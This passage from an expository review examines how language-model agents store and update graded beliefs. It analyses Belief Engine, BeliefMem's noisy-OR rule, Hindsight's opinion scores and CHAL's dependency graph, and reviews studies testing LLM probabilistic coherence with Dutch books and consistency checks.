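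Anchoring and uptake serve the same purpose as the open-mindedness level in the belief box, but because the rule is fixed, a researcher can say exactly how an uptake of 0.4 changes the effect of an argument of a given strength.

### What a rated argument is worth

The term 1 + sg takes the place of a likelihood ratio. In the simulated debates, neither the strength nor the weight exceeds 1, so no argument can count for more than a likelihood ratio of 2, which is low for some evidence. If a bankruptcy filing is 50 times more likely from an unreliable supplier than from a reliable one, the engine needs six separate arguments of maximum strength to move its belief as far as that one fact warrants, or twelve at an uptake of 0.4.

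Any argument rated above zero moves the stance towards its own side, so enough weak arguments can outweigh a strong one. At an uptake of 0.4, for example, nine arguments rated 0.1 outweigh a single argument rated 1.

The larger difficulty is that a quality rating is not a likelihood ratio. People can agree that an argument is clear and well made but learn nothing from it, because they would have expected to hear it anyway. An opponent instructed to argue against compulsory voting will produce good arguments against it whether or not it is a good policy. Murphy asked for two ratings of each piece of evidence, one for each possible answer, whereas the engine uses only one. *Belief Engine* acknowledges that crowd ratings of quality do not establish how much an argument should change someone's stance, and calls the update "Bayesian-inspired".

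The choice of scorer matters even if quality is the right thing to measure. In a check on 100 arguments, the classifier's scores correlated with the crowd's ratings at 0.72, although it had been trained on data of the same kind. The language model's scores correlated at only 0.09. The language model was much better at identifying which side an argument was on, and did so correctly for 94 of the 97 arguments in which it found a claim.

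The number of claims may matter more than their ratings. The language model split 20 of those 100 single arguments into several claims, each of which adds to the total. In a study of 500 simulated debates, the researchers compared this splitting with storing each message whole. Splitting produced an average of 6.34 claims per message, and the two debaters finished 1.09 closer together on a scale where the maximum distance is 2. Replacing the graded strengths with a constant of 0.85 had no clear effect on the final distance. So an opponent who makes many small points may move the agent further than one who makes a single strong point, and the outcome depends heavily on how finely the first step splits a message.

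The formula also gives the weight u to the agent's own later arguments. A stricter duplicate filter applies to these, but an agent can still strengthen its stance by talking. An agent's own argument is not usually new evidence for that agent. It could be useful if it made the agent notice something it had overlooked, as happened in Murphy's WorldAtlas forecast, but the engine cannot distinguish this from repeating a position in new words.

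### Control over simulated debaters

The researchers tested the two settings in 15-round debates about compulsory voting. The agent started with eight arguments in favour and faced a scripted opponent. With GPT-4o-mini as the debater, the agent's stance started at 0.93 and ended at 0.81 when its uptake was 0.2 and at −0.49 when its uptake was 1. When they held uptake at 0.4 and varied the anchoring, the final stance ranged from −0.37 at the lowest setting to 0.80 at the highest.

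It follows almost directly from the formula that more uptake means more movement, since u multiplies the strength of everything the opponent says. The size of the movement also depends on the language model. At an uptake of 1, agents running on Qwen 3.5 9B and Gemma 4 E4B finished at −0.96 and −0.99, while those running on GPT-4o-mini finished at −0.49. Reporting the uptake alone therefore doesn't fully describe the agent. These runs used an older version of the code, in which archiving an argument did not undo the movement it had already caused.

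A stored stance is useful in a simulation only if the agent's words reflect it. To check this, the researchers set the stance to 21 positions on each of ten propositions, had GPT-4o-mini write three responses at each position, and asked GPT-5.4-mini to judge the stance of each response without seeing the stored number. The judged and stored stances had a correlation of 0.959, and the judged stances were slightly less extreme, with a slope of 0.928. This result is strong, but the test was narrow. The prompts contained no conversation history or retrieved arguments that could have influenced the responses, whereas in a real debate the model would also read an opponent's case. No one has checked whether human readers would judge the responses as GPT-5.4-mini did.

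The researchers then compared the engine with agents that revise their own stance when prompted. They ran 50 debates for each method, on five topics. In each debate, two agents started at 0.75 and −0.75 and argued for 15 rounds. The same outside judge scored the final responses of all the agents.

| Method | Mean final gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Engine | 0.53 | 0.31 to 0.75 |
| Prompted self-updating | 1.12 | 0.97 to 1.31 |
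| Self-updating with retrieved arguments | 1.02 | 0.76 to 1.24 |

On all five topics, the engine's agents ended closer together than the agents in either alternative. A test that treats each topic as one observation gives p = 0.0625, the lowest it can give with five topics.

However, a small gap isn't a sign of better reasoning, and the researchers don't claim it is. The gap also depends on the engine's uptake, which they set to 0.2. At that setting, about a dozen opposing arguments of strength 0.85 are enough to bring an agent from 0.75 to neutral, and two messages contain roughly that many claims, though duplicates and the agent's own arguments slow this down in practice. At an uptake near zero, the stored stances would have stayed 1.5 apart, and the engine would presumably have produced the largest gap of the three. The comparison shows that these models, left to update themselves, moved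 less than the formula did at an uptake of 0.2, but it can't show which of them moved the right amount.

An earlier workshop version of *Belief Engine* reported that the engine's stances changed more smoothly and reproducibly than those of agents updated by a language model, as a deterministic formula with small steps should ensure. The later version acknowledges as a general limitation that the changes in stance largely reflect the rule, because researchers choose it and impose it on the model. It treats how language models revise beliefs without an imposed rule as a separate question.

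### Replaying human debates

Because the engine is meant to simulate people, the researchers also tested whether its formula could reproduce people's final opinions after a discussion. They used DEBATE, a dataset of four-person discussions among Americans on 107 controversial topics. Participants gave a private opinion on a six-point scale, exchanged short posts and chat messages with their group, and then gave their private opinion again. For each of 2,495 participants with usable records, the researchers started the engine at the person's initial opinion, fed it the arguments that person had received, and compared its final stance with the person's final opinion. No language model wrote any replies, so this tested the update formula alone. The researchers chose u and a using some of the discussion groups and measured the error on the others.

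The table gives the root-mean-square error, the square root of the mean squared difference between predicted and actual stances. The first alternative predicts that nobody changes their mind. The second adds up the signed strengths of the arguments received and multiplies the total by a single fitted weight.

| Participants | Number | No change | Weighted sum | Engine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2,495 | 0.489 | 0.488 | 0.466 |
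| Moved with the evidence | 542 | 0.718 | 0.689 | 0.395 |
| Moved against the evidence | 400 | 0.737 | 0.765 | 0.662 |
| Did not move | 1,379 | 0 | 0.037 | 0.006 |

For all participants together, the engine's error is about 5% lower than the error from predicting no change. The result is much better for people who moved with the evidence, but it overstates how well the engine predicts, because the researchers grouped people by their final opinions and then fitted separate settings to each group. Anyone who already knows that a person moved in the direction of the arguments can do well by predicting a large move in that direction. *Belief Engine* states that the groups are diagnostic and that nobody could assign a person to one in advance.

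Even the 5% may have little to do with the arguments. The anchoring setting multiplies the log-odds of a person's initial opinion, so a value below 1 pulls every prediction towards neutral before any arguments are counted, which neither of the alternatives can do. For the people who moved against the evidence, the best uptake was close to zero, so the arguments counted for almost nothing. The engine's error still fell from 0.737 to 0.662, and that improvement must have come from rescaling the initial opinions. The best settings for the whole sample were also a low uptake and a moderate anchoring. A baseline that moved everyone's initial opinion towards neutral and ignored the arguments would show how much the evidence adds, but the researchers don't report one.

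The replay gives little support to the log-odds formula in particular. In an earlier comparison, adding up the evidence on the stance scale did about as well: the difference in root-mean-square error was inconclusive, and the average error was slightly lower. It is also hard to infer from a final opinion how someone reached it. For 869 of 2,441 records, the researchers found two different pairs of settings that ended at the same stance after the same arguments, although the stances had differed by at least 0.2 along the way. A fitted uptake therefore doesn't reliably measure how open-minded a person is.

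### Rival conclusions and noisy-OR

The engine keeps one number for one proposition, whereas BeliefMem, the system in *Belief Memory*, stores a separate entry for each rival conclusion about the same subject, with a value between 0 and 1. For the web service that keeps timing out, the agent sees both "the service has failed" and "the service is limiting requests", with their values.

A language model extracts conclusions from each new conversation or episode and rates how strongly the observation supports each one. If a conclusion is new, BeliefMem stores the rating as its starting value but forces it into the range from 0.7 to 0.9, so even a guess that the model rated 0.1 enters the record at 0.7. If the conclusion is already there, a formula called noisy-OR combines the old value p with the new rating d:

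p′ = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d)

BeliefMem caps the result at 0.99. If an observation supports a different conclusion about the same subject, it lowers the existing conclusion's value to 0.25 and archives the old value.

Noisy-OR comes from models in which several independent causes could each produce an effect. If sixteen people each have a 10% chance of switching on a light, independently of one another, the probability that someone does is 1 − 0.9^16, or 0.81. Applied to evidence, the formula treats each observation as another independent chance to establish the conclusion. A belief at 0.1 therefore reaches 0.81 after fifteen further observations of strength 0.1. If all sixteen observations are copies of one email, they are right or wrong together, and the belief should stay at 0.1. BeliefMem's starting range excludes 0.1, but beliefs rise faster at the values it does use. A conclusion that enters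 at 0.7 reaches the cap of 0.99 after three more observations of strength 0.7.

Noisy-OR differs from Bayesian updating even when the observations are independent. It can't lower a belief, so even a rating of 0.1, which seems to mean that the conclusion is probably false, raises the value. The likelihood ratio implied by an observation also changes with the starting belief, whereas under Bayes's rule the same evidence has the same ratio whatever the starting belief. An observation of strength 0.1 raises a belief from 0.1 to 0.19, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 2.1, but it raises a belief of 0.8 only to 0.82, which corresponds to a ratio of 1.14. *Belief Memory* describes the stored values as "confidence scores used for ranking and updating, not calibrated probabilities", and the values for rival conclusions need not add up to 1.

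Scores of this kind can still help an agent. The researchers tested BeliefMem on LoCoMo, a benchmark of memory for long conversations, and on ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks, such as heating an object and putting it where it belongs. The LoCoMo score, F1, measures how much an answer's words overlap with those of the correct answer. The table's first row shows the best of the other memory systems, and the last three rows show versions of BeliefMem with something removed.

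| System | LoCoMo, F1 (GPT-4o-mini) | ALFWorld, tasks completed (Qwen3-Next-80B) |
|---|---|---|
| Best other system | 40.99 | 54.03% |
| BeliefMem | 42.38 | 59.88% |
| Rival conclusions kept, values hidden from the agent | 28.50 | 51.77% |
| Only the likeliest conclusion kept | 22.58 | 28.71% |
| New evidence not merged into old entries | 20.38 | 40.81% |

On ALFWorld, most of the benefit seems to come from keeping alternative conclusions. Success rises by 23 points when the agent can see several conclusions instead of one, and by another 8 when it can also see their values. On LoCoMo, the values appear to matter more, adding 14 points compared with 6 for the alternatives.

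But the LoCoMo figures are hard to reconcile with other evidence. Mem0, the best of the other systems tested on LoCoMo, also stores single conclusions. It scored 40.99 in its developers' tests and 35.20 when the BeliefMem researchers ran it, while the version of BeliefMem that keeps a single conclusion scored only 22.58. Removing the alternative conclusions must have damaged BeliefMem in a way that doesn't affect memory systems designed without them. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* found that careful updating made no difference on LoCoMo, where sources rarely contradict one another.

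The ALFWorld lead is also less secure than it looks in the table. BeliefMem built its memory from example runs of the game, and the 59.88% comes from using 1,500 of them. It completed 52.52% of tasks with 1,000 runs and 53.27% with 2,000, both slightly below the best other system, which had 3,000. With all 3,000, BeliefMem completed 58.66%. There is no obvious reason for success to peak at 1,500 runs, fall at 2,000 and rise again at 3,000. With 274 test episodes, chance can move a success rate by about 3 points.

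A separate experiment tested whether BeliefMem could recover from a false memory. The researchers picked 102 entries that pointed to the wrong action and ranked high in the agent's search results, while the correct conclusion was missing from those results. They then supplied a mix of correct and misleading observations over ten updates. In BeliefMem, the correct conclusion overtook the false one nearly twice as often as in a memory that kept only one conclusion, taking 4.75 updates on average.

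### Hindsight's opinion scores

In *Hindsight is 20/20* (Latimer, Boschi and colleagues, 2025), the language model judges evidence only by choosing one of four words. Their memory system, Hindsight, keeps the agent's opinions separate from facts about the world and the agent's own experiences. An opinion record contains a statement with a brief reason, a confidence between 0 and 1, the time the agent formed the opinion, and the people or things it mentions.

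The language model supplies the first confidence score when it forms the opinion. Its prompt includes a profile of the agent, with scepticism, literalism and empathy each set from 1 to 5, and a setting for how strongly these traits should influence its views. Two Hindsight agents can therefore form different opinions from the same evidence because their settings differ. In the researchers' example, both agents are given the same facts about remote work. A trusting, empathetic agent concludes that remote work is a net positive, while a sceptical, detached one concludes that it risks undermining consistent performance.

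After that, a rule takes over. When a new fact arrives, code looks for opinions that mention the same people or things or have a similar meaning. The language model decides whether the fact reinforces, weakens or contradicts each opinion, or is neutral. The confidence c then changes by a fixed step α:

- It rises to c + α if the fact reinforces the opinion, up to a maximum of 1.
- It falls to c − α if the fact weakens the opinion, and to c − 2α if the fact contradicts it, down to a minimum of 0.
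- It stays the same if the fact is neutral.

In the researchers' example, an agent believes with confidence 0.70 that Python is the best general-purpose language for data science. A fact about Python's many libraries raises this to 0.85. Facts about the speed and growing use of other languages then lower it to 0.55. These numbers fit a step of 0.15, with one reinforcement followed by one contradiction.

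Hindsight's rule is easy to follow, but it ignores how strong the evidence is. A passing remark and a decisive study each add 0.15 if they reinforce an opinion. Equal steps in confidence also don't represent equal amounts of evidence. Going from 0.50 to 0.65 takes a likelihood ratio of 1.9, going from 0.70 to 0.85 takes 2.4, and going from 0.85 to 1 would take an infinite one, yet Hindsight makes that last step after a single reinforcing fact. An agent that conditionalizes could never lower a credence of 1, but Hindsight lowers it at the next contradiction, so the score behaves more like an adjustable rating than a probability.

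The rule also handles rewording badly, because it carries the old claim's score over to the new claim and then lowers it. By the time the confidence in the Python example falls to 0.55, the opinion has become "Python is strong for data science but has trade-offs". This claim is easier to defend than the original, and the new facts about other languages support its second half, so confidence in it should arguably be higher than 0.85.

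Latimer and colleagues don't test whether the scores track anything. Hindsight did well on two benchmarks of conversational memory. On one of them, LongMemEval, it answered 83.6% of questions with a 20-billion-parameter open model, against 39.0% for the same model reading the whole history. But the questions on both benchmarks are about facts, and the researchers set the profile to neutral and its influence to low, so the gains are evidence for the way Hindsight stores and searches facts.

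Vectorize, the company that develops Hindsight, has since abandoned the scores. Its *Agent memory that learns* announces version 0.4.0, which deletes existing opinions and replaces them with "observations", summaries linked to their supporting facts. Vectorize says it made the change so that an agent can explain why it believes something as well as how confident it is. This answers the criticism in *Closing the Feedback Loop* that nobody could reconstruct why a score had dropped. Vectorize advises developers who relied on the old scores to judge a belief's strength by the number and recency of its supporting facts. Counting facts has the same weakness as noisy-OR if several of them come from one source.

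### Repeated, dependent and contrary evidence

The three rules differ most when evidence is repeated or contradicted. Suppose each system receives one report that the supplier is reliable. It then receives either the same report five more times or five reworded versions from people who all heard it from the same person. After the reworded versions, it receives one report that the supplier is unreliable. For the engine, which starts neutral, the table uses an argument strength of 0.8 and an uptake of 0.4, and converts the engine's stance to a probability. For BeliefMem, it uses ratings of 0.7. For Hindsight, it uses a first confidence of 0.70 and a step of 0.15.

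| Evidence | Belief Engine | BeliefMem | Hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| One favourable report | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| The same report five more times | 0.57 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Five reworded versions instead | 0.84 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| One contrary report after the reworded versions | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.70 |

All six favourable reports have one source, so the first three rows should be the same in every column. Only the engine meets this standard for exact repetition. In a controlled test, its stance did not change when equivalent evidence was repeated three or five times. Noisy-OR and Hindsight's step rule count a repeated report again, so an agent that uses them needs another way to filter incoming reports.

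None of the three treats the reworded versions as dependent, provided the wording differs enough to get past the engine's filter. The filter compares what claims mean, but dependence is about where they came from. The filter can therefore also discard independent evidence. If two buyers who have never met both report that the supplier delivered late, both reports should count, yet the engine is likely to treat them as near-duplicates and archive one. The engine records whether an argument came from the starting set, the agent or its opponent, but not where the speaker got it. The discount factor in Murphy's forecasting experiment doesn't solve this either, since it shrinks all the evidence by the same amount.

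In the engine, one opposing argument cancels one supporting argument of equal strength and weight, so an agent with a long record in favour of the supplier moves only a little. In Hindsight, one contradiction undoes two reinforcements, or more if some added nothing because the score was already at its maximum. In the table, one contradiction cancels all five reinforcements. The maximum also makes the order of the evidence matter. From 0.90, a reinforcing fact followed by a weakening one ends at 0.85, while the same facts in the opposite order end at 0.90.

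When a contrary report arrives, BeliefMem resets the old conclusion to 0.25, whether three favourable reports supported it or three hundred. A new rival conclusion enters at 0.7 or higher. If the rival is an old entry that had itself dropped to 0.25, any support lifts it above that. Taken literally, the rule always ranks the conclusion favoured by the latest observation first. *Belief Memory* criticizes ordinary memory systems because the next passing error can flip a corrected entry back. BeliefMem keeps the losing conclusion visible, and a single observation can restore it, but a passing error can flip its ranking just as easily.

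## Coherence among beliefs held at the same time

An agent that updates its beliefs one at a time can end up with beliefs that contradict each other. BeliefMem, for example, can store values for rival conclusions that add up to more than 1. If the strengths in a record are meant as credences, probability theory limits which combinations an agent can coherently hold.

### The laws and the betting argument

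Three rules generate all the others. Every credence lies between 0 and 1. A claim that must be true gets a credence of 1. If two claims can't both be true, the credence that one or the other is true equals the sum of their credences. It follows that the credences in a claim and its negation sum to 1, because exactly one of them is true. A conjunction also can't have a higher credence than either of its parts, and more generally, a claim can't have a higher credence than anything it entails.

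The classic argument for obeying these laws treats credences as betting prices. Suppose an agent gives 0.6 to "this supplier is reliable" and 0.5 to "this supplier is not reliable". It should regard 60 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if the supplier is reliable, and 50 cents as fair for a ticket that pays $1 if not. If a bookmaker sells the agent both tickets for $1.10, the agent loses 10 cents whether or not the supplier is reliable, because exactly one ticket pays. If the two credences added up to 0.9 instead, the bookmaker would buy both tickets from the agent for 90 cents and collect $1.

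The same trick works on conjunctions. Suppose the agent assigns a probability of 0.4 to "the order will arrive on Friday" and 0.5 to "the order will arrive on Friday undamaged". The bookmaker buys a ticket on the first claim from the agent for 40 cents and sells the agent a ticket on the second for 50 cents, so the agent is down 10 cents before either claim is resolved.

| Outcome | Ticket the agent bought | Ticket the agent sold | Agent's total |
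|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives Friday, undamaged | +$1.00 | −$1.00 | −$0.10 |
| Arrives Friday, damaged | 0 | −$1.00 | −$1.10 |
| Doesn't arrive Friday | 0 | 0 | −$0.10 |

A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Bruno de Finetti proved that, for any finite collection of claims, a bookmaker can construct one against an agent exactly when the agent's credences are incoherent.

A language model has no money to lose to a bookmaker, but incoherent probabilities can still lead it to make contradictory decisions. If software acts on every claim with a probability above 0.5, an agent that assigns 0.7 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation will act on both. Philosophers also disagree about whether the laws of probability apply to language models. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Are language models rational?* that norms of coherence apply to some language models but not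 to others.

### Negated, narrower and broader claims

To test a model's coherence, researchers need logically related claims but no answer key. Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, had GPT-4o write claims of uncertain truth, kept 517, and gave each one a negation, a more specific version and a more general version. One claim was that left-handed people have a slightly higher average IQ than right-handed people. Freedman and Toni checked every version by hand, since an absurd detail in a specific version would make the test too easy. They then asked seven models for the probability of each claim on its own, repeated each question five times, and averaged the answers.

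The table gives the share of claims on which each model failed. The open models were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters except for Mixtral, and the researchers ran them in compressed form.

| Model | Claim and negation miss 1 by over 0.10 | Specific version not rated less likely | General version not rated more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 94% | 41% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 | 77% | 41% | 25% |
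| Mixtral | 78% | 45% | 26% |
| Gemma | 66% | 55% | 49% |
| Gemma 2 | 83% | 38% | 21% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 53% | 37% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 59% | 34% | 26% |

Asking the models to reason step by step barely changed the averages. The figures for specific versions are poor, since a model that ordered each pair at random would fail half the time. People make the same mistake, which psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. An added detail can make a story sound more plausible even though it can't make the story more probable.

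The last two columns somewhat overstate the incoherence. The law requires only that the specific version be no more likely than the general one, but Freedman and Toni required it to be strictly less likely, because each specific version in their data rules out something possible. A model that gives both versions 70% doesn't reflect this difference, but it hasn't broken the law, and a bookmaker couldn't exploit its probabilities.

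### Consistency checks on forecasts

Coherence tests are useful in forecasting because researchers may wait years to learn whether a forecast was accurate. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) turned questions from forecasting sites and news articles into groups of logically related questions, then asked a model each question separately. They applied ten checks to eight models, each run with and without step-by-step reasoning.

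They measure incoherence by the profit that a trader could guarantee against a market maker whose prices start at the model's probabilities. For a claim with probability p and a negation with probability q, it is

−2 ln[√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)].

This formula is stricter near 0 and 1. Probabilities of 0.5 and 0.6 for a claim and its negation miss 1 by 0.1, and so do 0.89 and 0.01, but the first pair scores 0.010 and the second 0.057. The researchers counted any score of 0.01 or more as a failure. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed often:

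| Check | Law | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 58% | 52% |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of A get the same probability | 56% | 53% |
| Consequence | If A entails B, P(A) ≤ P(B) | 27% | 18% |
| Conjunction | P(A and B) lies within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 24% | 23% |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 41% | 66% |

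The model did almost as badly on paraphrases as on negations, so much of its trouble with negation may come from giving unstable answers to any reworded question rather than from misunderstanding "not". The lower failure rates on consequence and conjunction aren't strong evidence of better reasoning, because those laws allow a range of answers and a careless forecaster can satisfy them by luck, while the other laws require an exact match.

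More coherent forecasters also tended to be more accurate. On the questions from forecasting sites, the correlation between a forecaster's average violation and its Brier score was 0.92 for the conditional check and 0.60 for negation. On the news questions, it was 0.71 for the conditional check and −0.36 for negation. A forecaster that always answers 0.5 passes the negation check but fails the conditional check, because 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5. This may partly explain why the conditional check is more informative. Paleka and colleagues acknowledge that better models may simply be both more coherent and more accurate.

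Making a forecaster more coherent did not reliably make it more accurate. The researchers built a version of GPT-4o-mini that answered several related questions, found the coherent probabilities that a trader would bet on, and reported those instead. It became more consistent on the checks they had corrected for, but not reliably on other checks. If a model gives 0.7 to a false claim and 0.5 to its negation, changing them to 0.6 and 0.4 makes them coherent, but the false claim still has the higher probability.

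### Newer models

The models in both studies are from 2024 or earlier. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) tested fifteen models, including Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They showed each model a stock's last 60 daily returns and asked about the next day's return, which could fall into one of four ranges. Four ranges define 14 non-trivial events, such as "the return falls in the lowest range" or "the return does not fall in the lowest range". They asked about each event in a separate session, for 100 stock-date pairs, and used a program to search for the most profitable Dutch book.

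In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0 standard deviations, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The first two should add up to the third, but they add up to 0.7833. A trader who buys a third of a ticket on each of the narrow ranges and sells a third of a ticket on the wide one makes a guaranteed profit of 0.0111 per dollar staked. This is also the amount by which the model would have to change at least one of its probabilities to become coherent.

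The average profit was 0.0021 for the most coherent model, GPT-OSS-120B, and 0.199 for the least coherent, Mistral Small 3.2. So GPT-OSS-120B was typically about 0.2 percentage points from coherence, and Mistral about 20. The other thirteen models fell in between, so none of the newer ones was more coherent than GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from August 2025. Accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216, though the more coherent models tended to be more accurate.

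Even a model as coherent as GPT-OSS-120B became less coherent when the researchers added logically more complex questions, about two stocks together or about several days. A larger set of questions gives a trader more chances to profit from incoherence, so the researchers also compared sets of equal size. They found more incoherence in the sets whose events were more closely linked.

Irrelevant remarks had a larger effect, in some cases raising incoherence about tenfold. The worst was a note in which the user said their gut feeling was a probability of around 70%. Even "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way" made the forecasts significantly less coherent. One plausible explanation is that the model moves towards 70% both when asked whether an event will happen and when asked whether it won't. An agent's prompt usually contains many numbers, including the strengths of its other beliefs, and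 these might have the same effect.

Asking about all 14 events in a single prompt, by contrast, removed almost all of GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence. The model can evidently make its numbers fit together when it sees all the related claims. An agent that rewrites its whole belief state in one response has the same advantage, although its beliefs are rarely such an obvious set of alternatives. Averaging repeated answers helped little, because 95% of the answers were identical on all five attempts. The researchers tested these variations only on GPT-OSS-120B and only on stock returns.

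### One model, several sets of credences

A model's coherence also depends on how researchers extract its probabilities. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, used 160 items, each with three possible labels, exactly one of which applies. In 100 of them, the model decides whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither, and the other 60 are medical research questions. For each label, the researchers asked the model separately whether the label applied and whether it did not, which gave 480 pairs of answers.

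The tests covered Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe that returns probabilities instead of text, and Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary open model. Qwen's probabilities came either from its output probabilities for the words "yes" and "no" or from asking the model to state them.

| | Jev | Qwen, output probabilities | Qwen, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance of the sum from 1 | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
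| Average sum | 1.05 | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| Pairs with "yes" to both | 31 | 4 | 47 |
| Pairs with "no" to both | 1 | 196 | 10 |

Judged by its output probabilities, Qwen rejected both a statement and its negation in 41% of pairs. When the label was "entailment", the average probability was 0.11 for "the label is entailment" and only 0.42 for "the label is not entailment". *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (2024) predicted this kind of failure on theoretical grounds, arguing that a language model's probabilities for a sentence and its negation will add up to less than 1. But Qwen's stated confidences erred in the opposite direction, so any claim about the coherence of its credences needs to specify whether it refers to output probabilities or stated confidences.

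Jev did best on negation but worse on sets of three labels. When Li and colleagues asked Jev about each label separately, the three probabilities added up to 1.14 on average. When they asked it to choose among the labels, the probabilities always added up to 1 because the answer format requires it. The two sets of answers differed by an average of 0.09 per label, and rescaling the separate answers to add up to 1 did not reduce this difference. A designer can therefore guarantee that an agent's recorded probabilities are coherent, but the model may still give different probabilities when the question is asked differently.

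Sensitivity to wording probably explains some of Jev's failures too. When the researchers described each label's negation both as "not X" and as "either Y or Z", Jev's answers differed by 0.060, about as much as its average violation on negation. Some newer models may do much better. Li and colleagues cite a comparison with human judges in which GPT-5 almost perfectly satisfied the law that the probabilities of a claim and its negation sum to 1.

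### Neighbouring facts and misleading context

Beliefs can also support one another when no law of probability links them. A model that can correctly state where a mathematician studied, what he proved and which prizes he won seems less likely to confuse him with a colleague. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether such related knowledge helps a model keep its answer when the context is misleading.

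Xu and colleagues found 995 questions that Qwen3-30B answered correctly 30 times out of 30, so measuring its confidence by how often it repeated an answer would give 100%. When they added misleading context, its accuracy on these questions fell to 33.8%.

Their alternative is a score based on neighbouring facts. They collected 2,000 questions about facts that don't change and wrote about eight related questions for each one. If p₀ is the share of correct answers to the original question and p₁ to pₘ are the shares for its m neighbours, the score is

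S = p₀ × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m).

The second factor is the geometric mean of the neighbours' shares. Suppose a model always answers the original question correctly, always answers two neighbours correctly, and gets the other two right half the time. Its score is (1 × 1 × 0.5 × 0.5)^(1/4), or 0.71. If the model never gets one of the neighbours right, its score is 0.

The researchers then kept only the questions that a model had answered correctly every time, and compared the top 35% by score with the bottom 35%. In one test, the prompt included other agents who gave a wrong answer or discussed the wrong person or thing. In the other, it included a misleading text from a source such as a blog or an academic paper. The table gives the accuracy after this interference. Accuracy beforehand was at least 99% in every group.

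| Model | Other agents: low score | Other agents: high score | Misleading text: low score | Misleading text: high score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 74.0% | 84.0% | 79.2% | 87.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | 70.8% | 82.4% | 75.2% | 85.4% |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 77.3% | 88.1% | 77.8% | 87.1% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 71.4% | 81.3% | 80.3% | 88.2% |

Answers with high scores survived more often in all eight comparisons, by 7 to 12 points. The score therefore contains information about robustness that repetition doesn't. But these comparisons can't show that the score predicts robustness better than repetition in general, because they included only questions that were answered the same way every time. Testing that would require questions on which both measures vary.

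The score measures knowledge as much as coherence. A neighbour counts only if the model answers it correctly, so a model with a consistent but false picture of a mathematician's career would score 0. The score therefore can't be calculated for forecasts or moral questions, which have no answer key.

Xu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-32B on 100 facts it hadn't known, rewarding it for giving the same answer whatever text preceded the question. Its average accuracy under misleading context was 60.6%, compared with 33.4% for the better of two ordinary training methods. The training stabilizes wrong answers as well as right ones, and the researchers warn that someone could use the method to protect false beliefs from correction.

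### A graph that limits its own strengths

The studies discussed above measure how far a model's beliefs fall short of coherence. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (Giovannelli and Kent, 2026) describes a system, CHAL, meant to impose order on the beliefs an agent stores. CHAL stages debates on questions such as whether free will exists. Each agent keeps a belief state with seven kinds of entry: a thesis, definitions, assumptions, pieces of evidence, claims, opposing positions and uncertainties. The first five have strengths between 0 and 1. The researchers define these as subjective probabilities, so a claim at 0.9 has roughly a 10% chance of being wrong.

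The entries form a graph. Assumptions and evidence depend on definitions, claims depend on assumptions, evidence or other claims, and the thesis depends on the claims. The agent chooses the strengths of everything except the thesis, but code enforces a limit. No entry may be stronger than its weakest dependency:

s(v) ≤ the smallest s(u) among the entries u that v depends on.

A separate cap applies to an entry with no dependencies to support it. The thesis has its own formula. For n claims with an average strength of s̄,

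thesis strength = s̄ × n/(n + 1).

The second factor increases with the number of claims. By default, it is 1/2 for a single claim, so even a claim held with certainty gives a thesis strength of only 0.5. Users can change how quickly the factor approaches 1.

Agents change their belief states only through patches, each of which adds or updates one entry. Code applies the patches in order, follows the links from every changed entry, lowers any strength that now exceeds its limit, and recalculates the thesis. For example, the claim "the next order will arrive on time" might have a strength of 0.7. It depends on the evidence that ten earlier orders arrived on time, at 0.8, and on the assumption that past deliveries predict future ones, at 0.7. The thesis has two other claims, each at 0.8, so its strength is 0.575. If another agent then shows that some of the delivery records are wrong, and a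 patch lowers the evidence to 0.5, the code lowers the claim to 0.5 and the thesis to 0.525, and changes nothing else.

This is an advantage over a plain list of beliefs, and it follows AGM's principle of minimal change. Oddly, though, retracting evidence can lower a claim less than weakening the evidence would. When an agent retracts an entry, code sets the entry's strength to 0 and ignores it in later calculations. If the agent retracts the delivery evidence, the claim's only remaining dependency is the assumption at 0.7, so the claim can stay at 0.7.

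### Whether CHAL's numbers can be probabilities

The dependency limit is a law of probability only if the claim entails what it depends on. "All ten orders arrived on time" entails "the March order arrived on time", so the first claim can't be more likely than the second. But a conclusion rarely entails its evidence. For example, the next order may well arrive on time even if the old delivery records are wrong.

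Probability theory sometimes requires a claim's probability to exceed CHAL's limit. Suppose two independent pieces of evidence each have a probability of 0.6, and either one, if true, would guarantee the claim. The claim's probability is then at least 1 − 0.4², or 0.84, which is the chance that at least one piece of evidence is true. CHAL would allow it no more than 0.6. Adding a third piece of evidence with a probability of 0.3 would force the claim down to 0.3, although further support should never make a claim less likely.

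CHAL's limit is too high when a claim needs all its premises to be true. If two independent premises each have a probability of 0.8, such a claim has a probability of at most 0.64, but CHAL allows 0.8.

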